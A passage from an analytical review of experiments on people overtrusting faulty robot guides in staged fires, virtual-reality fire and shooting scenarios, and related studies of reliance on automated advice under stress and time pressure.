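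The participants also never shared a room with the robot. In their 2016 comparison, Robinette, Wagner and Howard found that people understood most robots' instructions about equally well in a simulation, on video and in person. But the researchers cite earlier work in which people were less willing to obey an unusual request, such as throwing textbooks in the bin, when the robot was on a screen than when it was in the room.

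A real robot may therefore keep followers that a simulated one would lose, as it did in the staged fire, where everyone followed. The Georgia Tech Research Institute pointed to a different contrast, saying the simulations lacked a realistic emergency scenario. However, realism alone does not easily explain the difference, because people in the mazes were quicker to abandon a bad robot when the researchers made the task more like an emergency.

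## Staged fires with a real robot

For the staged fire, the Georgia Tech researchers moved their online office evacuation into a real building. In both versions, a robot guided someone to a room, an emergency began, and the person chose an exit and then filled in a survey. Online, only 24% of people had followed a robot that took a roundabout route, and the researchers expected a similar share in the building.

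### The walk to the meeting room

The volunteers were mostly college students. According to Wagner's slides for a later talk, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, they received $10 and nobody told them about the emergency. They expected to follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and take a test on it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* The researchers also told them the study tested how well the robot could guide people to a room, which gave them a reason to notice if it did badly.

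In an interview for WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette described the robot as having a red base with four wheels, a sign on top reading "Emergency Guide Robot", and above that, two arms holding wands fitted with LEDs. The sign stayed unlit during the walk. The team had chosen this design in its earlier tests of how well people understood robots' instructions, so unclear signals were unlikely to be the reason if someone ignored the robot in the fire.

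In the main experiment, the hidden operator drove the robot along an efficient route for 13 people and a circuitous one for the other 13. Robinette said the detour made the walk "a little bit longer". This failure was milder than those in the online mazes, where people lost their bonus or their simulated life when the robot took a circuitous route.

### The alarm

In the conference room, with the door closed, each participant completed a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke until it set off a smoke alarm. Georgia Tech's Fire Safety Office helped with the research, and the university's ethics board had approved it.

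A participant who opened the door saw the same robot standing in the smoke, now with its sign and arms lit. It was pointing to a back exit that had no exit sign and that the participant had not known about. The participant could instead leave through the front door, which they had come in by and which had exit signs.

The researchers had a practical reason for using an unfamiliar exit. People tend to leave by the door they entered, and in his talk Wagner cites the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which killed 100 people, as an example of what can happen when a crowd converges on one exit. The team imagined groups of robots stationed around a high-rise building, pointing people to exits they would otherwise overlook. Such robots would be useful only if people would pass up a known exit for an unknown one because a robot pointed to it, which is the same behaviour the researchers found worrying.

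The layout made the robot's route somewhat more attractive. The smoke was in the hallway participants had entered through, so a careful person might have preferred another way out even without a robot.

### Who followed

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that all 26 people followed the robot to the back exit, half of them after watching it get lost. According to Ubergizmo (2016), 30 people started, but the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons and two more stayed in the room. If the two who stayed count as people who did not follow, the share falls to 26 out of 28, or 93%. Those two never faced the choice between the exits, but people in real buildings often stay put during an alarm, and a robot waiting in the corridor can neither help nor mislead them.

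All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, but five of the 16 in smaller follow-up conditions did not. News reports often give the impression that all 42 followed. Georgia Tech mentions 42 volunteers and then quotes Robinette saying that all of them followed the robot, which was true only of the main experiment. Wagner's *Statement of Research Overview, Experience, and Direction*, from around 2015, gives a different total, 41 out of 46, which also leaves five people who did not follow.

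The gap between this result and the online ones is too large to put down to luck, even with only 13 people. If people in the building had followed the circuitous robot at the 24% rate of the online office evacuation, the chance of all 13 doing so would have been less than one in 100 million. At 47%, the rate for the circuitous robot in the survival maze, it would have been about one in 18,000. The true rate in the building could still be below 100%, since all 13 could plausibly have followed the robot even if about one person in five would refuse.

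The effect of the bad walk on people's trust is harder to determine, because everyone in both groups followed the robot, and the count could not detect a loss of trust too small to change a decision. With the illustrative losses given earlier, an evacuee should follow as long as she puts the chance of bad guidance below one in four. If the detour raised her estimate from 5% to 20%, she would trust the robot much less but still follow it to the back exit. The result rules out the collapse in following that the researchers had seen online, but participants may still have taken the robot's mistakes into account.

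In Wagner's summary of the questionnaires, participants said they trusted the robot, though few had noticed the exit sign. They gave the emergency low scores for realism, but their scores on a confusion scale changed noticeably, so the alarm seems to have had some effect on them. Even those who missed the sign could have left through the front door, which they had all used to enter shortly before. Few of them seem to have weighed that door against the one the robot was pointing to.

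The researchers were most troubled by how readily people accepted the robot's label. They wrote that participants seemed "willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" even after seeing it make mistakes in a related task. Robinette similarly told WUSF that people will generally believe a robot that says it can do something.

### Breakdowns and a dark room

After everyone in the main experiment had followed the robot, the researchers tried three kinds of failure to find one bad enough to stop people from following it. Five people had a robot that an experimenter declared broken. Another five had a robot that had stopped moving, which Wagner calls immobilized. For the last six, the robot made its mistake during the emergency, pointing to a dark room with furniture blocking the way and no visible exit.

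| What the robot did | People | Followed | Stayed by the robot | Went to the front door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took an efficient route to the room | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Took a circuitous route to the room | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Broke down or stopped moving | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to a dark, blocked room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Nine out of ten people followed the robots that had broken down, which is in some ways more striking than the main result. Some of them may have thought somebody had fixed the robot, because they saw it lit up and signalling.

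Only the dark room stopped most people from following the robot. Two of the six people in that condition did as the robot directed, compared with 35 of the 36 in all the other conditions. If the dark room had made no difference, a split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 1,500 times. The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but six people are far too few to estimate how many evacuees would walk into a blocked room. The groups may also have differed in other ways, because the researchers ran these conditions after the main experiment.

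Only two of the six people went back the way they had come. Two others also ignored the robot's direction but stood beside it and did not move towards either exit, which in a real fire could be as dangerous as going into the dark room. Robinette said that the three people who went to the front door, including one from the breakdown conditions, asked the experimenter there what was going on. He had found nothing else that set them apart. They seem to have been looking for someone better informed than the robot, and it is unclear what they would have done if no one had been there.

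The dark room was also an unusually visible error. Many errors that would matter in a real fire can't be seen from the corridor, such as sending people towards a stairwell that has filled with smoke behind a closed door. An evacuee sent there could judge the robot only by its record, and in this building a poor record deterred one person in 23 from following it.

### How the researchers explained it

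The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure", which people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. Wagner offered a somewhat different explanation in the same Georgia Tech announcement, saying that people seem to believe robots know more about the world than they do and never make mistakes. Two years later, *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) similarly proposed that people might assume a robot has knowledge that it lacks. Robinette compared the robot to satellite navigation, which people keep using even though everyone has a story about being sent the wrong way.

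These explanations have different practical consequences. If people defer to the robot because it looks official, removing the sign and lights should reduce their deference. If they defer because they think it has information about the fire, removing them would make little difference, and telling people what the robot can and cannot detect would help more.

The experiment could not separate the two, because every participant met a robot with the same label and lit arms. It also had no condition in which a person, or a sign without a robot, pointed to the back exit. Without those comparisons, it is impossible to tell how much participants were responding to the robot itself and how much to being given directions in a smoky corridor. The researchers raised other possible explanations, including that participants were being polite or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the study.

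They also had to explain why these results conflicted with their own simulations. Wagner suggests that virtual tests may not capture the "visceral nature" of situations that call for trust, and that some factors may lead people to disregard a robot's reputation. In the online office evacuation, the robot also got lost on the way to a room, and most people abandoned it. The conflict is therefore not explained by the idea that people excused the real robot because it had only failed to find a meeting room, not an exit.

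The real office differed from the online one in several other ways. The robot was physically present, people could smell the smoke, and experimenters were in the building. The participants were different too. In one group of 114 who took part in the online office evacuation, the average age was about 32, well above that of most college students. Any of these differences could have raised the share of people who followed the robot, and the researchers did not vary them one at a time.

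The practical conclusion in the 2016 paper was that robots dealing with people in dangerous situations "must either work perfectly at all times" or clearly show when they are malfunctioning. An earlier failure had put off only one person out of 23, so it is easy to see why the researchers did not want to rely on evacuees to spot a faulty robot. Wagner said the more important question might now be how to keep people from trusting such robots too much.

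### Later evacuations with physical robots

Wagner moved to Pennsylvania State University, where his group has run more evacuations with physical robots. The largest, reported in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), had 112 participants, who had come for a human-robot experiment and did not expect an emergency. The researchers set off a smoke alarm, and a robot offered to lead people to an exit that was further away and less familiar.

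Overall, 95.28% of participants followed the robot. No whole number of people out of 112 gives that percentage, but 101 out of 106 does, so the researchers probably left a few people out of the calculation. If so, five people declined. The result is compatible with the one at Georgia Tech, where all 26 participants followed, because if 95% of people follow a robot in a staged emergency, everyone in a group of 26 will follow more than a quarter of the time. The lower figure comes from about four times as many people, so it is probably the better guide to how often people follow a robot that has done nothing wrong.

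The Penn State researchers also compared people alone with people in groups, and two ways of using robots. Their earlier paper *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) studied two such methods: shepherding, in which one robot leads the evacuee all the way, and handoffs from one robot to the next. People got out faster with several robots, but the time they waited before setting off did not differ between the conditions.

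Being in a group did not noticeably delay people at Penn State, whereas passive companions in Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room kept most people from reporting the smoke. A robot that addresses people directly may make it harder for everyone to wait for someone else to act. Robinette made roughly this point when he said that a robot that comes up to you is harder to ignore than an alarm. But the companions in the older experiment were deliberately unresponsive, while the ordinary participants at Penn State may have encouraged one another to go.

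Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, studied 14 people in another physical evacuation to model how an evacuee moves when following a robot. Such a model could help show whether a robot is going too fast for the person behind it, or how a route would work with more people. The sample is too small to show much about how many people would refuse to follow.

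### Whether anyone has replicated the 2016 result

One of the two findings in the Georgia Tech result is that nearly everyone will follow a robot to an unfamiliar exit when an alarm goes off. Only this finding has support from a later staged evacuation, the larger Penn State study, which used different participants and robots.

The second finding, that people follow a robot minutes after watching it fail, is the surprising one. The Penn State abstract mentions no earlier error by the robot, so its participants apparently had no particular reason to doubt it. No one appears to have published a direct replication in a physical building, with a robot that first guides people badly and then directs them away from a door they know. The evidence for the second finding from staged fires therefore still consists of 23 people at one university, 22 of whom followed the robot. Thirteen of the 23 had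 the circuitous robot, and 10 had robots that broke down or stopped.

Another problem is that even the better-supported finding comes from overlapping teams, since Wagner co-authored both the Georgia Tech experiment and the larger Penn State study. A laboratory with no connection to either could settle much of the question with a modest experiment that randomly assigned people to a good robot, a bad robot or no robot. Placing the exit sign where participants could not miss it would also help. If they still walked past it to follow a robot they had just watched get lost, it would be much harder to argue that they had merely failed to notice the other way out.

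Such experiments take more work than online ones. Researchers need a building they can fill with smoke, the cooperation of fire officers and a plausible cover story. They also need new participants each time, since anyone who has been through the staged fire, or heard about it from a friend on campus, will no longer be surprised by the alarm.

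## Virtual reality experiments with fire and gunfire

Immersive virtual reality (VR) lets researchers test whether people will follow a robot towards a fire or a gunman without putting them in danger. Each participant sits in a chair and wears a headset that tracks their movements and shows them a simulated building.

*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a virtual reality environment that Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues developed at Penn State and the University of California, Merced. Colin Holbrook, who runs the Merced laboratory, came to robots from anthropology and social psychology. According to UC Merced's *How I AI*, briefings on drone swarms funded by the US Air Force alarmed him because he thought the discussion lacked a proper understanding of the people who would oversee the machines. The Air Force's research office has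 funded the VR work, which has since expanded to include robots that intervene against a gunman. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg and Wagner, 2025) describes this newer work.

### From the laboratory to the first building

A participant first meets a physical robot in the laboratory. The robot explains that she will tour possible new campus buildings and give feedback on them, and that a separate program will randomly choose which buildings they visit and what happens there. When asking for her consent, the human researchers say the events could be anything from a class to a life-threatening emergency, so she has some warning, unlike the volunteers in Georgia Tech's staged fire.

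The participant sits in a swivel chair and wears shoe attachments that let her walk in the virtual world by sliding her feet. When she puts on the headset, she sees a virtual copy of the room she is in, with the furniture and the robot in the same places. The South Korean journalist 홍 (2026) reports in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* that the copy even included the red stapler on the desk. The robot then sends her to a lift in a part of the laboratory she has never seen. The real laboratory has no such lift, but she cannot know that. She presses the button and the tour begins.

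In the first building, the robot shows her round for a few minutes and then reminds her that she can go wherever she likes and pick things up. She explores for two minutes while the robot follows. It later tells her that any exit she can see will take her back to the lift, and asks her to choose one and lead the way out.

Holbrook and colleagues consider this step critical. At Georgia Tech, participants may have thought they had to follow the robot to complete the study. Someone who has just wandered off and picked her own exit is much less likely to think so. She might still suspect that the researchers would prefer her to follow, since all the robot's instructions so far have been part of the experiment.

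### The second building

On the second tour, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors and wanders about, acknowledging its confusion, before it finds the room where the participant rates the building in a questionnaire on a virtual tablet. A few seconds later, an emergency begins, either a shooting or a fire.

In the shooting, she hears gunshots and screams, and simulated bystanders run past. The gunman kills one of them in front of her, and a nearby window shatters over her. She can hide behind a large whiteboard in the room, and she can see other people escaping through nearby exits. The robot gives her a series of bad recommendations. It first tells her to hide when she could leave, then tries to take her to a distant exit near the gunman. In the 2022 version, the robot asked anyone who had hidden for a minute to peek out of the door, then made another navigation error in the hallway.

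In the fire scenario, smoke quickly fills the building and bystanders collapse in it. The robot leads the participant through smoky hallways and, as in the shooting, away from clearly marked exits.

The researchers have added physical sensations to make both emergencies more convincing. 홍 describes a device worn round the neck that emits a smoke smell, a heater that simulates the fire's warmth, and the team's own recordings of screams and breaking glass. In 2023 Holbrook and colleagues were also equipping a suit with 90 channels of electrical stimulation so that a simulated injury would hurt. Pain would give participants a reason to avoid danger, which they lacked in the online mazes.

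The 2023 design assigns each participant to one of three conditions. In two, a robot asks the participant to follow it; one of these robots is humanlike and the other much less so. In the third, the robot says, "There is an emergency, I will power down", and shuts down, leaving the participant to manage alone.

### How many people followed

The main results appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior* in late 2026. About 300 students took part, and 홍 reports that 59% of those whose robot offered to guide them walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire. The humanlike robot led 69% of people into danger and the other robot 49%. When the robot shut down, everyone immediately fled or hid. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* also reports that nearly three in five followed.

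The 59% is exactly halfway between 69% and 49%, so it evidently leaves out the people whose robot shut down, and the two groups with a working robot seem to have been about the same size. If each of the three conditions had about 100 students, the true share who would follow the robot is probably between 52% and 66%. This estimate is far more precise than any from the staged fires, where only 23 people saw the robot fail before the alarm.

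These percentages combine the fire and the shooting, which could hide a large difference. An overall rate of 59% could mean that the robot led 59% of people astray in each emergency, or 40% in one and 78% in the other. There is reason to expect a difference, because participants can see smoke and people collapsing in it, but may have to guess where a gunman is from the sound of his shots and might reasonably hope that a robot can locate him more accurately. Hiding is also a sensible response to a gunman but seldom to a fire in the same building. Designers of fire evacuation robots would need the fire figure by itself.

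The experiment also can't show how much the robot's two errors discouraged people from following it. Every robot in the 2023 design gets lost, so there is no competent guide for comparison. Perhaps 59% would have followed a robot with a perfect record, or perhaps 90%. The result does establish that two openly admitted mistakes don't stop most people from following a robot past safety, which matters for anyone hoping that a robot can protect people by admitting its faults.

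### What the powered-down robot rules out

The earlier experiments had no equivalent of the third condition, in which people were left alone. None of these people ended up in danger, which rules out several objections. Some of them should have if participants were treating the emergency as a game and walking towards the fire out of curiosity, if the virtual building was too confusing for people to find an exit, or if its layout drew them towards the danger whatever the robot did. If about 100 people were left alone, the share of similar people who would go the wrong way by themselves is probably below 4%.

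Most participants who followed the robot therefore did so because of its guidance. The control also weakens one of the Georgia Tech researchers' explanations for their own result, that participants knew they were in no real danger. The students in VR knew this too, at least in principle, but without a guide they acted as though the danger mattered.

The shutdown does much less to explain why people obeyed. The Christian Science Monitor listed politeness among the explanations from 2016, and that fits the result, since nobody has to be polite to a machine that has switched itself off. Demand characteristics, the cues from which participants infer what an experimenter wants, fit it too. A student who thinks the study requires her to follow the robot will do so when it asks and look after herself when it stops asking, which is the pattern the researchers found. The lesson about exits in the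 first building is better evidence against this explanation than the shutdown.

Attention is another possible explanation. People watching a moving, talking robot may not notice the exits they pass, but once it goes still, they have to look around. Those who followed the robot might have trusted it no more than the others did, but noticed less of the building.

The condition also doesn't quite test what people do without a robot, because the robot announces the emergency before it shuts down. Survivors of real fires often spent minutes working out whether anything was wrong. The announcement spares participants that stage, although gunfire and a shattered window leave little doubt anyway. The shutdown also makes it clear that no help is coming. People might have acted more slowly if the robot had stayed on and said nothing.

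Like the staged fire experiment, this one had no condition in which a person gave the same directions. The gap between the two robots shows that the guide's form makes some difference, but the experiment can't show whether either robot has more influence than a person would.

### Humanlike robots

With about 100 people in each group, a gap as wide as that between 69% and 49% would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. The size of the effect is less certain, plausibly anywhere from 7 to 33 percentage points. UC Merced also reports that people were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones. Holbrook says participants often treat the machines as social partners, and advises designers to avoid making robots too humanlike in some settings.

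It is less clear that the human likeness itself was responsible. The 2022 design compared RoboThespian, a commercial humanoid, with Emergie, a pair of arms on a small wheeled base called a TurtleBot. They differ in size and movement as well as in how human they look, and a tall robot is easier to keep in view in a crowded or smoky corridor. Comparing only these two robots cannot show which difference mattered. The Merced laboratory also uses another humanoid, Ameca, and machines shaped like dogs and tanks, which would allow a better test.

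The same group found a weaker effect in a different task. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians in ambiguous images and then gave them a robot's opinion. People trusted the most humanlike virtual robot only modestly more than the least humanlike one. In another experiment in the paper, it made no difference whether a humanlike robot was physically present or on a screen. The robots' advice was random, and participants knew it could be wrong. Even so, about two-thirds changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them, according to UC Merced's *Study* (2024).

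A robot's form may matter more in an evacuation than in an image-judging task because an evacuee has to stay close to the robot and watch where it goes, while a person judging an image needs only its answer. This is only a guess, since the tasks differ in many other ways.

The results of Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) seem to point in the opposite direction. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, they found that people grew more suspicious of a humanoid that made errors, especially when it was an expressive conversation partner. According to George Mason University's account of the research, participants were more engaged by the expressive robot than by a motionless one, but their trust in it fell faster and further once it started behaving badly. The team also measured activity in the front of the brain with a wearable scanner, levels of the hormone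 oxytocin in saliva, and whether people followed the robot's advice.

After getting lost twice, the humanlike guide in the VR experiment kept more followers than the plain one, although that evidence might suggest it would keep fewer. The two findings are compatible if the humanlike robot started with a larger advantage and lost only part of it. Suppose that, if neither robot had made mistakes, 95% of people would have followed the humanoid and 60% the plain robot. The errors would then have reduced the humanoid's share by 26 points and the plain robot's by 11, leaving the humanoid 20 points ahead.

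The VR researchers collected data that could test this. Participants rated how likeable, intelligent and alive the robot seemed in the first building and again in the second, after the errors but before the emergency. If the humanoid's ratings fell further between the two questionnaires, its mistakes did lower participants' opinion of it more. The results may also differ because expressiveness and appearance have different effects. Ayaz and colleagues varied how animated a robot was, while the VR experiment compared two different bodies.

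### Who followed

홍 reports that students who had a favourable view of robots were more likely to follow one into danger. This bears on whether their trust was calibrated, because liking a robot is not evidence that it can find the way out. Students who watched the robot take the same two wrong turns had the same grounds for doubting it, whatever they thought of robots in general. Even if other robots had worked well for a student, that experience should count for little against two failures by this one in this building.

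The finding is a correlation with several possible explanations. People who like robots may forgive their mistakes, or may spend more time looking at them. The measure may also partly reflect how much people liked their particular guide, rather than robots in general. In that case, the humanlike robot may have drawn more followers because people found it more likeable.

Holbrook and colleagues planned to answer such questions with data from the headset and hand controllers. The headset records where people look, including whether they look at an exit sign, how long they watch the robot and how much they scan their surroundings. Pupil width and grip strength serve as signs of arousal. The researchers wanted to know, for instance, whether arousal makes people follow the robot more and stops them from noticing exit signs.

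These measures could settle whether the students who followed the robot had noticed the exit signs. If they looked straight at a sign and walked on, they passed up a way out that they had seen, but if they never looked at one, they may not have known they had a choice. The same uncertainty made the staged fire hard to interpret. The pupil measure is harder to use because pupils also widen in dim light, and a corridor gets darker as it fills with smoke. In 2023 the team described its analysis as exploratory and said that it would preregister any promising predictors and try to replicate them.

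홍 gives no figures for gaze or arousal but reports the researchers' interpretation that extreme stress narrows what people see and consider, and strengthens an instinct to rely on others. The researchers think this instinct becomes dangerous once people regard a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. The link with liking fits the second half of this interpretation, but a simpler explanation would also fit, which is that people who enjoy robots enjoy following them.

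### Told to stay

A guide can also harm people by telling them to stay where they are, as the "stay put" advice did at Grenfell Tower. UC Merced reports that over half the participants in one of its studies delayed their evacuation because a robot told them to stay.

How worrying this is depends on the emergency, which the university does not specify. American guidance for shootings is usually summarised as "run, hide, fight", in order of preference. A student who hides at a robot's suggestion while others escape through a nearby door is taking the second-best option, but many careful people might do the same. In a fire, a person who waits in a room can lose her only way out as the corridor fills with smoke.

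Staying in a room also takes less trust than following a robot towards gunfire, which requires overcoming fear at every step. Frightened or uncertain people often stay put without being told. Measuring how much of the delay the robot caused would require comparing these participants with people whose robot had shut down, to see how many in the shutdown condition chose to hide and for how long. The finding that everyone in the shutdown condition reached safety does not show this, because it counts hiding and leaving together.

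### Why 59% is not a fall from 100%

All 26 people in Georgia Tech's main experiment followed the robot. The VR experiment asked people to do such different things that the difference in results doesn't show that people are more sceptical in VR, or that students had grown warier of robots in the intervening decade.

| | Staged fire, main experiment | VR experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of a possible emergency | None | Mentioned at consent |
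| Practice in leaving without the robot | None | Chose an exit in the first building |
| Errors before the emergency | A detour, for half the participants | Two navigation errors, for everyone |
| How the robot guided people | Stood still and pointed | Spoke and led the way |
| Where it directed them | An unfamiliar exit | Past safety, towards fire or gunfire |
| Share who followed | 26 of 26 | 59% |

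Most of these differences should have made people in VR less willing to follow the robot. They had seen it fail twice, they had practised leaving without it, and they could see or hear what it was leading them towards. The robot's speech and movement may have made them more willing, since a machine that stands in a corridor and points is probably easier to ignore. People may also behave differently in a headset than in a real building, which could have raised or lowered the figure.

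The small follow-up at Georgia Tech, in which the robot pointed to the dark, blocked room, is a closer match. Participants there could also see during the emergency that the direction was bad, and two of six obeyed. With so few people, the true rate could be from about 4% to 78%, so the VR result is easily consistent with it. The two laboratories' results suggest that nearly everyone will follow a robot to an exit they don't know, and that a sizeable share will keep following when they can see that something is wrong.

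The lower percentage is also the stronger evidence of overtrust, because following the robot was harder to justify in the fire than at Georgia Tech. The Georgia Tech robot at least pointed to a real way out, while participants in the fire walked past a usable exit towards the flames behind a robot that had already got lost twice. Following the robot was somewhat easier to justify in the shooting, where a student who could not tell where the gunman was might have had no safer plan of her own. But the students whose robot had shut down faced the same uncertainty, and all of them found a safer plan.

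## What danger and time pressure do to deference

Many people abandoned a faulty robot in the online simulations, but nobody did in the main staged fire. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that danger may explain the difference. In their view, people who feel unsafe may trust a faulty robot more, partly because following it lets them share the blame for a bad outcome. The Georgia Tech researchers thought time pressure made participants more willing to treat the robot as an authority. The staged fire could not test either idea, because every participant faced the same alarm.

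### What an alarm changes

An alarm usually brings time pressure, a feeling of danger and uncertainty about which route is safe, but these don't always occur together. A traveller late for a train in an unfamiliar station is rushed and unsure of the way, but in no danger. Someone who smells smoke beside her own front door may be frightened but know exactly how to get out.

Danger, uncertainty and time pressure should also affect a careful evacuee differently. With the illustrative losses used earlier, 5 for searching alone and 20 for bad guidance, she should follow a robot that is wrong less than a quarter of the time. If greater danger triples both losses, that threshold stays the same. Danger gives her more reason to defer only if it increases the loss from searching alone by a larger factor than the loss from bad guidance. Uncertainty about the exits gives her more reason to defer because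 it increases only the loss from searching alone. Time pressure matters because it can prevent her from checking the robot's advice, for instance by looking down the other corridor first.

Evacuation experiments introduce danger and time pressure together. In the usual procedure, as Wagner describes it, the robot offers to lead the way out only once the emergency has begun, so nobody receives the same offer in calm conditions. Most of the evidence on the separate effects of danger and time pressure therefore comes from other tasks, in which people take advice from a computer or a robot.

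### Less time to check advice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's predictions. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0, for ignoring the prediction, to 1, for adopting it. An expert who first said 20%, saw a prediction of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. Some of the increase may not be deference, because the scale counts any change between the two rounds as reliance. The experts' unaided estimates were less accurate under the countdown, and noisier first estimates could raise the score by themselves.

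Wrong advice overturned correct judgements equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) in each condition. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but that comparison rests on very few cases.

*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) found a clearer effect in a simulated drone task, where participants looked for targets with help from an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have alone. Time pressure made them comply, and they then did as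 well as the aid or better. When Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people plan simulated missile strikes, participants used the automation more often under time pressure but did not significantly change their strategy.

Other results conflict with these. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people relied on automation less when time was short. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI support in medical emergencies, describes a study in which people were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation when they had more time.

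The difference may depend on how much effort it takes to use the advice. A doctor who has already reached a diagnosis needs time to reconsider it, so time pressure may make her more likely to keep it. An evacuee often sees the robot's pointing arm before she has made any plan, and she can understand the gesture almost immediately. If effort does explain the difference, time pressure would increase deference more in evacuees than in doctors, but no one seems to have tested this with a guide robot.

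### Higher stakes without a clock

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) varied the consequences of an error without limiting time. The 52 people in the analysis diagnosed an invented disease in computer-generated creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI system that was wrong on 12 of 40 images. One group read that the disease was mild and expected a bonus of £1.50. The other read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and expected £4.50, which they would start to lose if their accuracy fell below 90%.

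People in the higher-stakes group took longer to decide with the AI, but they were no more accurate and accepted its wrong advice more often. In the lower-stakes group, people who took longer were much more likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI disagreed. Johnson's estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference in the higher-stakes group. Johnson suggests that people who cannot verify their own judgement may defer to the AI under pressure. This resembles the idea of shared blame that Ullrich and colleagues propose.

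This is the best experimental support for the idea that higher stakes increase overtrust, but both groups gave the task the same median importance rating, the maximum of 5, so the life-threatening disease may not have felt any more serious than the mild one. The higher-stakes group also had a harder accuracy target, which could have made them doubt themselves. Worrying about a £4.50 bonus is also very different from fearing a fire.

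### Doubt about one's own judgement

The drone experiments that Holbrook and colleagues published in 2024 set no time limit on decisions, but they produced more deference than the medical tasks. Participants saw a series of eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. Before the 12 rounds of this task, they saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike.

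The robot disagreed at random half the time. When it did, the 135 students in the laboratory changed their identification in 58% of cases, and the 423 adults online did so in 67%. When it agreed, people almost never changed their identification. The students' first answers were right 72% of the time, but their final answers were right only 54% of the time when the robot had disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%.

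Uncertainty explains much of this deference. Students who kept their answer despite the robot's disagreement had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who switched. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Anyone who believed the robot was better at the task had good reason to switch, so the mistake was overrating the robot.

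The mistake was also hard to detect. Participants never learned which answers were right. Two independent judges who are each right 72% of the time would agree on about 60% of the photographs, or seven out of 12. The robot agreed on six, so its record gave almost no sign that it was guessing. Evacuees who watched a guide robot get lost had much better evidence that it was unreliable.

The stakes did influence people's choices in one respect. People were more willing to give up an "enemy" identification than a "civilian" one, apparently because they were reluctant to kill even in a simulation. But the researchers say the task was not particularly stressful, so the results show that people can defer heavily without much fear or any deadline.

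Research on other kinds of advice supports the idea that uncertainty increases deference. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* reports that, across three experiments, people relied more on an algorithm's advice when questions were harder, even after accounting for the quality of the advice. Among the pathologists, those with more years of experience relied less on the AI. An evacuee in an unfamiliar building is like a novice facing a hard question, whether or not she is afraid.

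### Narrowed attention and the wish for company

Fear could also affect people directly, by narrowing what they notice. The virtual reality researchers favour this explanation, and it fits the Georgia Tech participants who looked at the robot and missed the exit sign. But nobody has reported how many people would miss that sign while following the robot when there is no emergency, and the robot might hold their attention just as well then.

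Another proposal is that people under threat seek company and follow whoever is near. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that this tendency could extend to robots. People tend to see human qualities in machines, and resisting that takes mental effort. A demanding emergency may leave them less able to make that effort and more eager to bond with a teammate. The drone experiments did not test this explanation.

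Two experiments with human companions give little support to the idea that stress makes people defer more. *Social learning under acute stress* (Cingl, 2018) put 140 people through either a stressful procedure or a control procedure, then tested how much weight they gave to other people's decisions. Measurements of the stress hormone cortisol, heart rate and mood confirmed that the stressful procedure had caused stress, but the stressed participants gave others' decisions no more weight than the control group did. However, the stress came from outside the task, so participants had no reason to think that copying others would make them safer.

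*Crowd Behaviour during High-Stress Evacuations in an Immersive Virtual Environment* (Moussaïd, Kapadia and colleagues, 2016) simulated the conditions of a fire more closely. Groups of 36 people, each at a computer, tried to escape from the same simulated building. Only one of four exits was open, and some participants could see an arrow pointing to it. The low-stress version had no time limit, and people earned points for escaping. In the high-stress version they had 50 seconds, lost points if they failed, and faced dim light, flashing red lights and fires at the blocked exits.

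Under high stress, most of the uninformed people quickly went the same way. They followed more because they were packed closer together and saw more neighbours moving. The researchers had expected stress to make each person more inclined to imitate others, but a person who saw a given amount of movement in one direction was about as likely to join it whether or not stress was high. The statistical test could have missed a modest increase in the inclination to imitate, because it only showed that the two patterns of response were more alike than random data would be.

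Crowding of this kind might greatly increase the number of people who follow a robot, though it would have no effect in an empty corridor. Once a few people followed the robot, others could join them, including people who had never seen the robot or its mistakes.

### A faulty robot in a quiet house

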